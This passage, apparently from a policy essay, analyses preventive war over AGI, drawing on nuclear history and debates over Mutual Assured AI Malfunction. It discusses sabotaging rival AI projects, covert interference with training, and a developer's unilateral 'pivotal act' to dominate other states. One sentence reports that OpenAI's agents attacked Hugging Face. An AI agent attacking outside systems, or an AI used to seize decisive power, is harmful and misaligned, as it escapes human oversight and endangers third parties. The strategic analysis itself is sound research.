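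The case is weaker evidence on preventive war. The Soviet Union had just lost around 27 million people and had no good means of attacking American cities. It also had less to fear from waiting, because the Americans had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948 and the Red Army could threaten to overrun western Europe in reply. Stalin did not face the overnight collapse in prospects that an imminent pivotal act might bring to a rival state.

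### The Americans who wanted to use their lead

Some people in Washington wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal, and their reasoning resembled the case for a pivotal act. They believed that they were the responsible party, that the other side would be dangerous once armed, and that their advantage would not last. The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) that such thinking was more common inside the US government than people had assumed.

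In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for talking to a journalist about bombing the Soviet Union. In a private 1953 memorandum, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to begin a war at the best moment. His administration's security policy later ruled out preventive war.

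The reasons for this restraint were both moral and practical. American planners doubted that they could win quickly, and they expected their European allies to suffer the consequences. An AGI that made a bloodless victory possible would remove the practical objections and perhaps weaken the moral ones. The United States didn't think it had a decisive advantage, so the episode is only modestly reassuring about what a leading state would do with one.

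The United States again considered striking first when China was developing a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the story from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was very worried about a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop it or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials studied air strikes, sabotage and other options, but a State Department analysis concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its bomb the next month.

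The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China's nuclear facilities than the United States had. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow struck them. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb. Moscow may only have wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating, and it succeeded.

Officials in these cases seem to have made something like the calculation in the ten-period example. In 1964 they held back because they estimated that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify a strike. A government that took superintelligence seriously could hardly conclude the same about a rival's superintelligence.

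### The programmes that states did bomb

States have attacked other states' nuclear programmes. During the Second World War, Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied German nuclear research. Iranian aircraft damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, at the start of the Iran-Iraq War, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr several times later in that war. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria did not retaliate.

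Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), studied attacks on nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000, including attacks that states seriously considered but didn't carry out. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country if they had fought it before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, and if its government was highly autocratic. From Washington's point of view, China fits this description fairly well, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. But the study is weak evidence about AGI, because almost every target in that period was far weaker than its attacker.

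The simplest count of past nuclear programmes suggests that a rival would not strike first. Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. No foreign state deliberately bombed any of these programmes before the country had its bomb, although rivals considered it in several cases. The programmes that states did bomb belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. Once a country has nuclear weapons, attacks on its nuclear sites are very rare. Iraq, when it was already losing the Gulf War of 1991, fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor and missed, at a time when Israel almost certainly had a nuclear arsenal.

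The record suggests that governments talk about preventive strikes much more than they carry them out, and that they strike when they think they can bear the retaliation. The main competitors in AGI are the United States and China, which can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. A middle-sized country that hosted a leading developer would have more reason to fear a strike.

The Israeli raid on Osirak also gives a would-be attacker reason for caution, because it may have prompted the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that Iraq had no well-organised effort to build a bomb before the raid, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to launch one, secretly and with far more money. Others still think the raid bought valuable time.

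Almost the whole range of methods has been used against Iran's nuclear programme. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked around a thousand uranium centrifuges in about 2010, and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders. Nine days later American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a site at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in response, with enough warning to avoid deaths. Afterwards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify where Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was.

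The attackers did a lot of damage but could no longer track what remained. An attack on an AGI project might have the same result, since the surviving researchers would have good reason to work in secret.

Data centres have become targets too. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentions that Iranian missiles hit Amazon Web Services data centres and knocked some American military systems offline. Iran was fighting the United States, not trying to stop an AGI project, but the attack shows that a much weaker country can hit commercial data centres on which the American armed forces depend.

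### Would AGI be worth a war?

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive strike on an AGI project is. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect states to answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Burdette and Demelash consider a strike much less likely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, their RAND working paper, examines whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or deny them to a rival, and sets out the variables on which the answer depends.

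Beliefs about AI are among the most important of these. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, sums up the published version of the RAND work as saying that the race will make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how much AI could change the world may make leaders more careful, but it may also give them a reason to attack somebody. Keeping quiet would leave leaders unprepared for a very powerful technology. Clark finds it natural to prefer informing people, though he doesn't think this settles the matter.

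The race argument has the same problem, because anyone who warns that a pivotal act could let one country rule the rest also tells the other countries that they should be afraid.

A RAND summary reproduced in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that not knowing what AGI will be like might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. The second effect seems stronger at present, because few leaders would risk a nuclear war over something that may be twenty years away. That reason for waiting weakens as signs of the danger become clearer.

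The governments concerned may not be thinking much about a first strike yet. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about the day after someone develops an AGI. Participants advising the US government disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they understood "AGI" differently. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. That is worrying, because those procedures give officials a chance to ask whether the intelligence is right. However, participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, so they may be bolder than they would be in office.

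China's reaction would depend on what it expected to lose. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, asks whether China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall from power or China would no longer be a great power. It points out that the gap between the two countries matters, not who crosses some line first. If the best Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as the best American AI, China is unlikely to lose so much and has little reason to attack. To strike first, China would also have to notice the danger in time.

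A developer that wants to save the world alone needs a large lead over its rivals. If it keeps that lead small enough to calm them, it probably can't stop them.

### The nuclear deterrent

One reason for China to stay calm is that its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To escape that threat, a country would have to find and destroy a rival's entire arsenal at once, or build a perfect defence. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find other ways of delivering its bombs. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead therefore couldn't safely invade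 a nuclear-armed one.

If Fearon is right, the ten-period example is too pessimistic. The weaker state will still have bargaining power later, because it can still make a war unbearable. In that case, the developer's AGI can't safely force a nuclear power to close its AI projects unless the other side doesn't regard this as an attack. Fearon's argument is more convincing for the next few years than for a mature superintelligence, whose methods nobody can predict. Rendall and colleagues mention that others have compared trying to predict them to gorillas speculating about how humans might defeat them.

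Governments would also have to accept Fearon's argument. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers think AGI can do. A state that fears a rival will soon be able to disarm it in a first strike could attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Brundage adds that a state may feel compelled to use force first if it thinks its deterrent is about to become useless. A weaker state might respond by letting machines decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. This would make the state harder to disarm but also more likely to start a war by accident.

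Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AGI project into three approaches familiar from deterrence theory. The project's owner can protect it by hardening or concealing it, threaten to retaliate, or make the rival prefer to leave things as they are, for instance through transparency or by sharing the technology. A developer determined to act alone has mainly the first two options, because sharing its technology would give away the lead it needs. But threats work badly against sabotage that nobody can trace, and concealment may frighten the rival it is meant to keep out, as in Schelling's story.

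### Why Rendall and colleagues are still worried

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AGI would cause a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China doing that.

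Yet they don't rule it out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. A state might do the same rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's best AIs were rapidly improving themselves. The comparison is fair, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and he and Khrushchev ended the crisis with concessions on both sides. An AGI project might offer less to trade, because a state can't give up knowledge the way it can withdraw missiles.

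War could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which Beijing claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Such a war seems more plausible than a sudden raid on a data centre in California or Guizhou. The United States and China already plan for a war over Taiwan, and leaders who would never start one over a computer program might take greater risks in a dispute that also determined who got the chips.

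A rival could also use a project's dependence on foreign suppliers to delay it without starting a war. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with today's supply chains could have Chinese devices hidden in its data centres, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. In the ten-period example, the rival attacks when the cost is below 4, and untraceable sabotage might cost far less than that.

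Rendall and colleagues apply these worries to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to keep a healthy lead, so that it could use part of that lead for safety work and negotiate international rules from a position of strength. They object that he seems to assume that China will not start a preventive war while the United States is building its superintelligence, and that the United States could afterwards intimidate China or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner's plan is more cautious than a company's pivotal act, because it ends in negotiation and is backed by a state, but it still works only if the rival does not react during the most dangerous years.

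They also doubt, based on public evidence, that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither country shows the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Governments that expected a decisive contest would be unlikely to behave this way. But if American leaders keep describing a race, China may feel it has to join one. On this point, the evidence for the race argument consists of statements and plans made long before anyone has an AGI.

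### A think tank's report and a Chinese reply

Americans have also considered the possibility that China is ahead. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. Its recommendations include exercises on when and how to intervene against another country's AGI, preparations for stealing one, and diplomatic channels.

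TechRadar reported, more dramatically, that Stokes wanted to bomb Chinese data centres, but the passages it quotes describe a series of options, beginning with sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs come last, and Stokes calls them the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. TechRadar attributes these passages to the report, but they don't seem to come from it. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes said at an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting a Chinese AGI effort.

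Listing an option and calling it dangerous is not the same as recommending it. One of the quoted sentences is about sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", which could as easily describe what China might do to the United States. Still, Stokes did want American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify such measures, which goes beyond idle speculation.

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times answered with an angry editorial that called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The editorial stressed CNAS's close ties to official Washington, naming Kurt Campbell, a co-founder who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It warned that extreme ideas could become policy when think-tank staff return to government, and that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers,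 chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It called for open international cooperation on AI.

The Global Times editorial illustrates how suspicion can grow out of very little. Stokes was not in government, China had no AGI, and he himself described the option at issue as the most dangerous, yet the newspaper presented it as a possible preview of American policy. A company that actually planned to disable Chinese computers would arouse even more suspicion. However, the editorial had an obvious propaganda purpose and was not a decision by the Chinese leadership. It contained no threat to strike American data centres and no call for Chinese companies to hurry.

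TechRadar asked whether China may bomb American data centres if the United States may bomb Chinese ones to keep AGI out of the wrong hands. The commitment problem gives both governments the same reason to strike, because neither can promise how it will use an AGI that it doesn't yet have.

### The developer's own government

A foreign state has to weigh nuclear retaliation before it attacks, but the developer's own government can send officials, lawyers or police without that risk. The worst a company can do in return is sue, move its staff abroad or let them resign. In the ten-period example, the government's cost of acting might be 0.5 instead of 4 or 100, and success is close to certain. A government that learned of a company's plan to take decisive power, even for good purposes, would therefore have a stronger reason to intervene than any foreign rival, and would probably do so first.

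American history shows how far such powers go. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of the country's fissionable material and strict control over nuclear information, so no private company could have built a bomb on its own. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who seized an AI company without Congress's approval might face the same obstacle, though two months may be a long time in the final stage of an AGI project. With Congress's approval, the obstacle would be much smaller.

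The government could halt the project, which would reassure other countries, or take it over and continue. A takeover is at least as likely, given that a commission advising Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. The company's safety researchers might then leave or end up working for the military. A foreign power that had been unsure what a private company intended would now see a hostile state with the same AI, and it might take the seizure as a sign that the AI was nearly ready.

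If the company hides its plan from its own government, it risks losing everything when officials find out. If it asks for the government's support, the plan becomes a national one, and other states will treat it as one. The company can do little to reassure those states, even by sincerely offering inspections or limits on how it will use its AGI, because its own government could overrule the offer the next day.

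## Does the comparison with mutually assured destruction hold?

The United States and the Soviet Union each had reasons to strike first, yet neither attacked the other in more than forty years of rivalry. Many strategists credit mutually assured destruction (MAD) for this, and some hope that a similar balance could stop any country from using AI to dominate the rest. In such a balance, a developer who wants to save the world alone would face rivals ready to wreck its project.

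### How MAD works

A nuclear power can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive one. The United States spread its warheads among bombers, missiles in hardened silos, and submarines that were hard to find. A Soviet first strike would have destroyed some of these weapons, but the rest could still have devastated the Soviet Union. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought the ability to kill about a quarter of the Soviet population and wreck half of the country's industry was enough to deter an attack. The Soviet Union built forces that could do the same to the United States.

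Weapons that can survive a first strike also give leaders time. A president who hears that missiles are coming can wait to find out whether the report is true, because the submarines could still retaliate the next day. The false alarm Stanislav Petrov dealt with in 1983 was especially dangerous because the Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles, which a first strike might have destroyed.

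In Tan's formula for this kind of standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the probability that the attack disarms the enemy completely. With a cost of 10, damage of 200 and a 10 per cent chance of success, winning would have to be worth more than 1,900. If the damage doubles, the threshold rises to 3,700. A more destructive nuclear war is therefore a better deterrent, provided that a country that doesn't attack is safe.

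### Why a missile shield looks like a threat

Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy builds a shield that can stop 150. If the country attacks first, 850 warheads get through, so the shield is nearly useless. But if the enemy attacks first and destroys 850 warheads on the ground, the shield can stop all 150 that remain for retaliation.

In Tan's formula, a shield raises the probability that a first strike succeeds. If that probability rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the value winning must have to justify an attack falls from 1,900 to 220. The other side will notice this, whatever the shield's builder intends.

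McNamara and President Johnson tried to explain the problem to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey in 1967. Kosygin was indignant, because he thought it was moral to defend one's people and immoral to attack others. Five years later the two countries nevertheless signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences and limited each side to two small sites, later cut to one. They also promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to monitor each other. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't permit one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

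President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is probably the closest historical parallel to a well-meant bid for decisive advantage. In March 1983 he called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" with a shield against missiles. He acknowledged in the same speech that such defences could look aggressive if combined with offensive weapons. Within days the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov said the United States was trying to disarm his country.

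Reagan offered to share the technology, and he seems to have meant it. When he repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share their dairy machinery. The two men had come close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory and Reagan refused. However sincere he was, Reagan couldn't bind later presidents to his offer, so the commitment problem remained.

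The Soviet Union didn't attack, though, or rush to build a similar shield. Pavel Podvig, who examined Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), found that Soviet officials soon identified ways to avoid that race and concentrated on better missiles and on weapons against satellites. Some of those programmes outlived the Soviet Union. After the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia went on developing weapons to get past American defences. When President Putin presented several of them in 2018, he gave the withdrawal as his reason.

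SDI shows that a rival may treat a protective project as a threat even when its leader is sincere. But the Soviet Union could respond slowly, because the shield was decades away, might never work, and was cheaper to defeat than to build. A state that expected a pivotal act within a year would have none of these reasons to wait.

### From *Beyond MAD?* to MAIM

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, thought nuclear deterrence would not be enough to keep the peace in a world with AGI, even if people kept control of the AGIs. Well before any open war, a belligerent state could have its AGI work out how to ruin a rival's economy, or spread code that disrupts power grids and communications. They also expected companies and rogue groups to join the race. Retaliation is a poor threat against a rogue group, which may have no territory to lose.

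Their first recommendation was a single AGI project under a United Nations agency, modelled on the International Space Station. *Optimising society to constrain risk of war* describes their related idea of a "Benevolent AGI Treaty". They did not propose replacing MAD with another balance of threats.

The discussion of force became more open in 2023, when Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that the countries that signed should enforce it on those that didn't, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

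*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes something closer to MAD. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They expect sole control of superintelligence to give a country dominance over all others, and they think everyone is in danger if that country loses control of the AI. They expect rivals who understand this to sabotage the project before either can happen. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already exists in an early form.

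A state would begin with mild measures and go further only if they failed:

1. Spying on the rival's AI projects to find out how advanced they are.
2. Covert sabotage, such as interfering with the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI.

Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

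Under MAIM, states would have to tell each other which AI projects they consider intolerable, prepare the means to sabotage them, and distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. They should build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agree to inspections. They should also leave their AI projects vulnerable enough for rivals to disable, much as the ABM Treaty required both superpowers to leave their cities open to attack.

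MAD and MAIM differ in more than the weapons involved:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does each side threaten? | To destroy the enemy's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
| When does it carry out the threat? | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival can use its AI to dominate |
| Is the trigger visible? | Satellites and radar can detect a large missile attack within minutes | Large data centres are visible, but the abilities of the AI inside are much less so |
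| Does the damage last? | For decades | Perhaps for months or years, because developers can rebuild and may have copies |
| What happens if deterrence fails? | Nuclear war | A war over the sabotage, or a superintelligence that one state controls or nobody does |

### Can sabotage restore deterrence?

Tan argues that nuclear-style deterrence fails in the AGI race. A country that holds back from nuclear war survives if its enemy holds back too, but holding back from deploying an AGI doesn't protect it from a catastrophe caused by a rival's AGI. The prospect of a bigger catastrophe therefore deters a nuclear first strike but not the deployment of an AGI.

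Tan doesn't include sabotage, but it is easy to add to the earlier example, in which the AGI is worth 40, costs 10 to deploy and is safe with probability 0.8. Suppose each side can stop the other's project with probability m, and the owner of a stopped project still loses its investment. Racing is then better than waiting for the rival to race only if (1 − m) × 0.8 × 40 exceeds 10, so sabotage deters the developer if it works more than about 69 per cent of the time.

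To deter a developer who believes its own AGI has a 0.80 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.70, sabotage has to work about 81 per cent of the time. MAIM could therefore discourage a race in principle, but the developer who most wants to save the world is harder to deter than one who only wants to win.

This calculation also supports an objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. In the example, sabotage deters only because the developer could save its investment by not racing. Once it has spent the money, it has nothing more to lose by continuing, unless it fears a wider war.

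Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that MAIM is useful even against a state it fails to deter. Such a state would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research. If rivals threaten the riskiest methods most, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignores every warning, its rivals will at least learn its intentions. These benefits are more modest than deterrence, and the last is alarming, because rivals who are certain that a state is hostile may go to war.

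### Would an attack stop the project?

Mazarr, one of the three RAND authors, later repeated their main objections and added his own in the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

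In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. A computer worm that destroys hardware would be hard to spread across different types of chips in data centres with different owners. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed both projects.

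Strategists call a threat to spoil a project deterrence by denial. If that threat is too weak, a state can turn to deterrence by punishment and threaten to destroy other things its rival values. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need threats of punishment to work, which would make it much more dangerous. A government assured that it would only have to threaten data centres might end up threatening ports or power stations.

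Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident in sabotage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They add that fixing these weaknesses would be slow and would make a laboratory less competitive. These are good reasons to expect long delays, but they don't show that anyone could permanently stop a determined superpower.

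Delay might still be valuable if people used the time well. In Tan's model of safety research, an AGI that is 80 per cent likely to be safe after four years would be 87 per cent likely to be safe after five. But sabotage could also destroy safety work, and a developer that had just lost a year to it might be unwilling to spend another on precautions.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that China could probably steal an American model and so remain competitive. A defender of MAIM replied below their article that such theft is arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. But it would also give a second country a dangerous AI, which is what a developer planning a pivotal act wants to prevent.

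### Would anyone dare to attack?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, and ask whether MAIM has them:

- a clear red line;
- an attack that the victim can see coming;
- an attacker that the victim can identify;
- weapons that survive a first strike;
- retaliation that is very likely to succeed;
- weapons that are hard to lose control of;
- an understanding of all this on both sides.

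They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them (the red line, the visibility, the identifiable attacker and the shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a project when it sees a threat, before any attack. The victim doesn't need to know who did it, since the prospect of anonymous sabotage can be enough to deter. They are right that a checklist for retaliation doesn't fit. But a state that attacks first must be able to see the danger and must believe that attacking won't cause something worse. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either condition holds.

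The United States said in its nuclear policy review of 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging attack, even a non-nuclear one, with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney take this to include cyberattacks, and think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to show that deterrence can work without a precise red line, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. If the threat is that effective, however, it should also discourage China from attacking an American data centre. (The intact grid proves little by itself, because rivals may have had no wish to attack it.)

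Hendrycks and Khoja think the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme is a better comparison than mutually assured destruction. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the attackers lost track of its uranium, so the same approach might not go well between the United States and China.

Norms also discourage states from attacking AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training an AI as a normal activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but nuclear deterrence came to sound reasonable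 only after two cities had been destroyed, and a state might need to act against an AI project before any event had made the danger as plain.

### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace rested on each side knowing it could not get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to carry one out, at least against data centres. He would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies and computers harder to damage.

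In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a similar lesson from the Cold War. They want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja want states not to heavily protect AI projects, because rivals could see this as a drastic escalation.

Both sides can find support in nuclear history. Hardened missile silos helped keep the peace because they protected a country's ability to retaliate, while a shield over cities threatened the peace because the shielded country could attack with less fear of retaliation. A hardened data centre could have either effect, depending on what it runs, and outsiders may be unable to tell what that is. If it runs the hospitals and banks of a country roughly level with its rival, protecting it removes a temptation to strike. But if it contains an AI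 that could soon disarm the rival, the rival loses its last chance to prevent that.

Mazarr believes the second case is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps, so that no country gains complete superiority at any single moment. Even a brilliant AI, he argues, would need time to validate discoveries and manufacture new weapons. Wildeford and Delaney likewise noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small gap in time could become a huge gap in ability once AIs do all the research, because a country might make years of progress before its rival caught up. If Mazarr is right, resilience looks better, and nobody will have the decisive advantage needed to perform a pivotal act.

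### How visible is an AI project?

A state can respond to a rival's AI only if it notices the danger. MAIM's supporters have proposed watching for what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs designs its own successors without human researchers. Abecassis doubts that a rival would recognise one in time. AIs will probably take over research bit by bit, so a state could always take one more small step without clearly crossing the line. Progress in programming also tends to bring progress in AI research, even if nobody aims at it, and developers can greatly improve a model after training it. Even the developers have trouble predicting what it will be able to do.

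Speed makes this worse, because if a recursion took days or weeks, spies might not report it until it had already produced a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give months to years. They add that states don't need to agree on an exact line in advance, since they can explain their concerns as technology develops, and early sabotage would itself be a warning. Much of the law also relies on vague words such as "reasonable", but courts hear evidence and can correct mistakes, whereas a government that misreads a vague line may attack before the mistake is found.

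Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering enough of them in data centres. Outsiders can monitor factories and buildings far more easily than research, though such a line would also delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could help states commit to earlier lines. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

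AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the fullest account of what spies could miss. Its author, Jason Ross Arnold, thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus too much on chips, computing power and data centres, when better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much. The research may also take place in many laboratories at once. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might watch the chips and miss a new method that leads to superintelligence.

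Arnold's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that R1 matched recent American reasoning models and caused something of a panic in the United States. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Yet DeepSeek had publicly released a preview of R1 two months earlier. If governments can overlook a model that anyone can try, they could certainly overlook one that a developer keeps to itself.

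Large data centres are much easier to find, like the radar at Krasnoyarsk. But while a satellite photograph shows roughly what a radar is for, it wouldn't show that a data centre had switched from serving chatbots to running an intelligence recursion. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer.

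Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose also that a government's analysts would detect this nine times in ten, but would raise the alarm in 5 per cent of harmless years too. An alarm would then have only a 27 per cent chance of being real. A leader under MAD can wait for better evidence because the submarines are safe from attack, but waiting under MAIM might mean losing the only opportunity to act.

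States would also have a reason to mislead each other. A nuclear power wants its enemies to know that its weapons would survive an attack, but a state close to superintelligence would prefer its rivals to think it was behind, and Arnold expects it to spread false information to convince them. A spy who can measure a laboratory's progress, as MAIM requires, can probably also steal its secrets. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States, given lax security in American laboratories and close ties between Chinese companies and their government, although many Chinese companies publish their models.

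Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could start a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states will spy and prepare sabotage whether or not the practice has a name, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make it safer. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might otherwise choose war if it lost hope of slowing its rivals or stealing their models. They have a point, since the fear comes from what a superintelligence could do. But Arnold's and Mazarr's worry also applies to the doctrine, because governments that have prepared to attack on ambiguous evidence may be quicker to do so.

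### If MAIM is unstable, is a lone developer any safer?

Wildeford and Delaney complain that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't make clear whether they are predicting how states will behave or recommending it. A developer thinking of acting alone has to worry about the prediction even if the recommendation is bad. A rival might sabotage or attack a project that looks like a bid for dominance, whether or not the threat of such attacks would keep the peace.

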